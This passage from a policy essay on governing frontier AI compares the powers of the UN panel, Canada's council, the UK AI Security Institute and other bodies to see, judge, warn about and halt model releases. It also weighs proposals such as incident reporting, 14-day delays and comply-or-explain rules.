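The paper also proposes a separate supervisor inside each laboratory, with independent funding and authority to halt large training runs, releases of very capable models and agents working outside a closed test environment. That supervisor would formally have all four abilities. Its power to halt this work would initially rest on a contract, and the authors accept that a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw, so lasting oversight would need legislation. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

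Governments have made broader proposals with less detail. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, and indicated that there should be an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to develop a framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He had earlier noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities. Verification would require access to companies' models, which the UN's current panel lacks.

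### Whether a council can do more than sound an alarm

| Body | See | Judge | Tell | Compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Published research and what companies disclose | Many experts, but no testing of its own | Yes, without UN approval | No |
| Canada's council | No known right of access | Mixed expertise, part time | No known right to publish | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, if companies cooperate | Strong | Yes, but as part of a ministry | No |
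| Outside evaluators | What the company lets them see | Strong | Within the terms of access | No |
| US executive | Some models before release | Can use government specialists | If it chooses | Yes |
| Proposed judging body | Companies' answers | Judges answers, not models | Yes | No |

None of the advisory councils described here can oversee frontier AI, since none can stop a release. Some are also less able to warn of dangers than is commonly thought. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI's audit, when the incident was already well known. The brief may still have been useful, because it explained to governments what the incident meant. But to warn of a danger, a council has to notice it before everyone else does, and for that it needs access to test results and incident reports.

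Legislators can fairly easily give a council access to AI companies' information by requiring the companies to report serious incidents to the council and the regulator at the same time, and by letting a few vetted members read confidential evaluations. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep that number small, as the EU's rules do.

Whether a council should also be able to delay a release is harder to decide. If a two-thirds vote of its members automatically delayed a model for 14 days, experts would have time to check a serious suspicion, and two weeks is short compared with the time needed to develop a model. But binding votes would give companies more reason to pressure members, which is also an argument against giving the EU's panel such votes. A company whose release was delayed would also, rightly, want to appeal, and a council has no staff or procedures for appeals.

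A comply-or-explain rule seems better. After a council's warning, the regulator would have 14 days to act or publish its reasons for not acting. Without such a rule, a regulator may not use the powers it has. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A public warning with a deadline would have made it harder for the regulator to keep holding back. But the rule only works if the regulator has the power to stop a model. In a country with no such regulator, a duty to respond would produce only a statement from a minister.

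A council with access to confidential tests would also need staff who understand the tests. In Britain, the obvious place to borrow such staff would be the AI Security Institute, but it is part of a ministry, so this would bring back the problem of ministry secondees. The council could instead hire one or two people from outside evaluators or borrow them from another country's institute.
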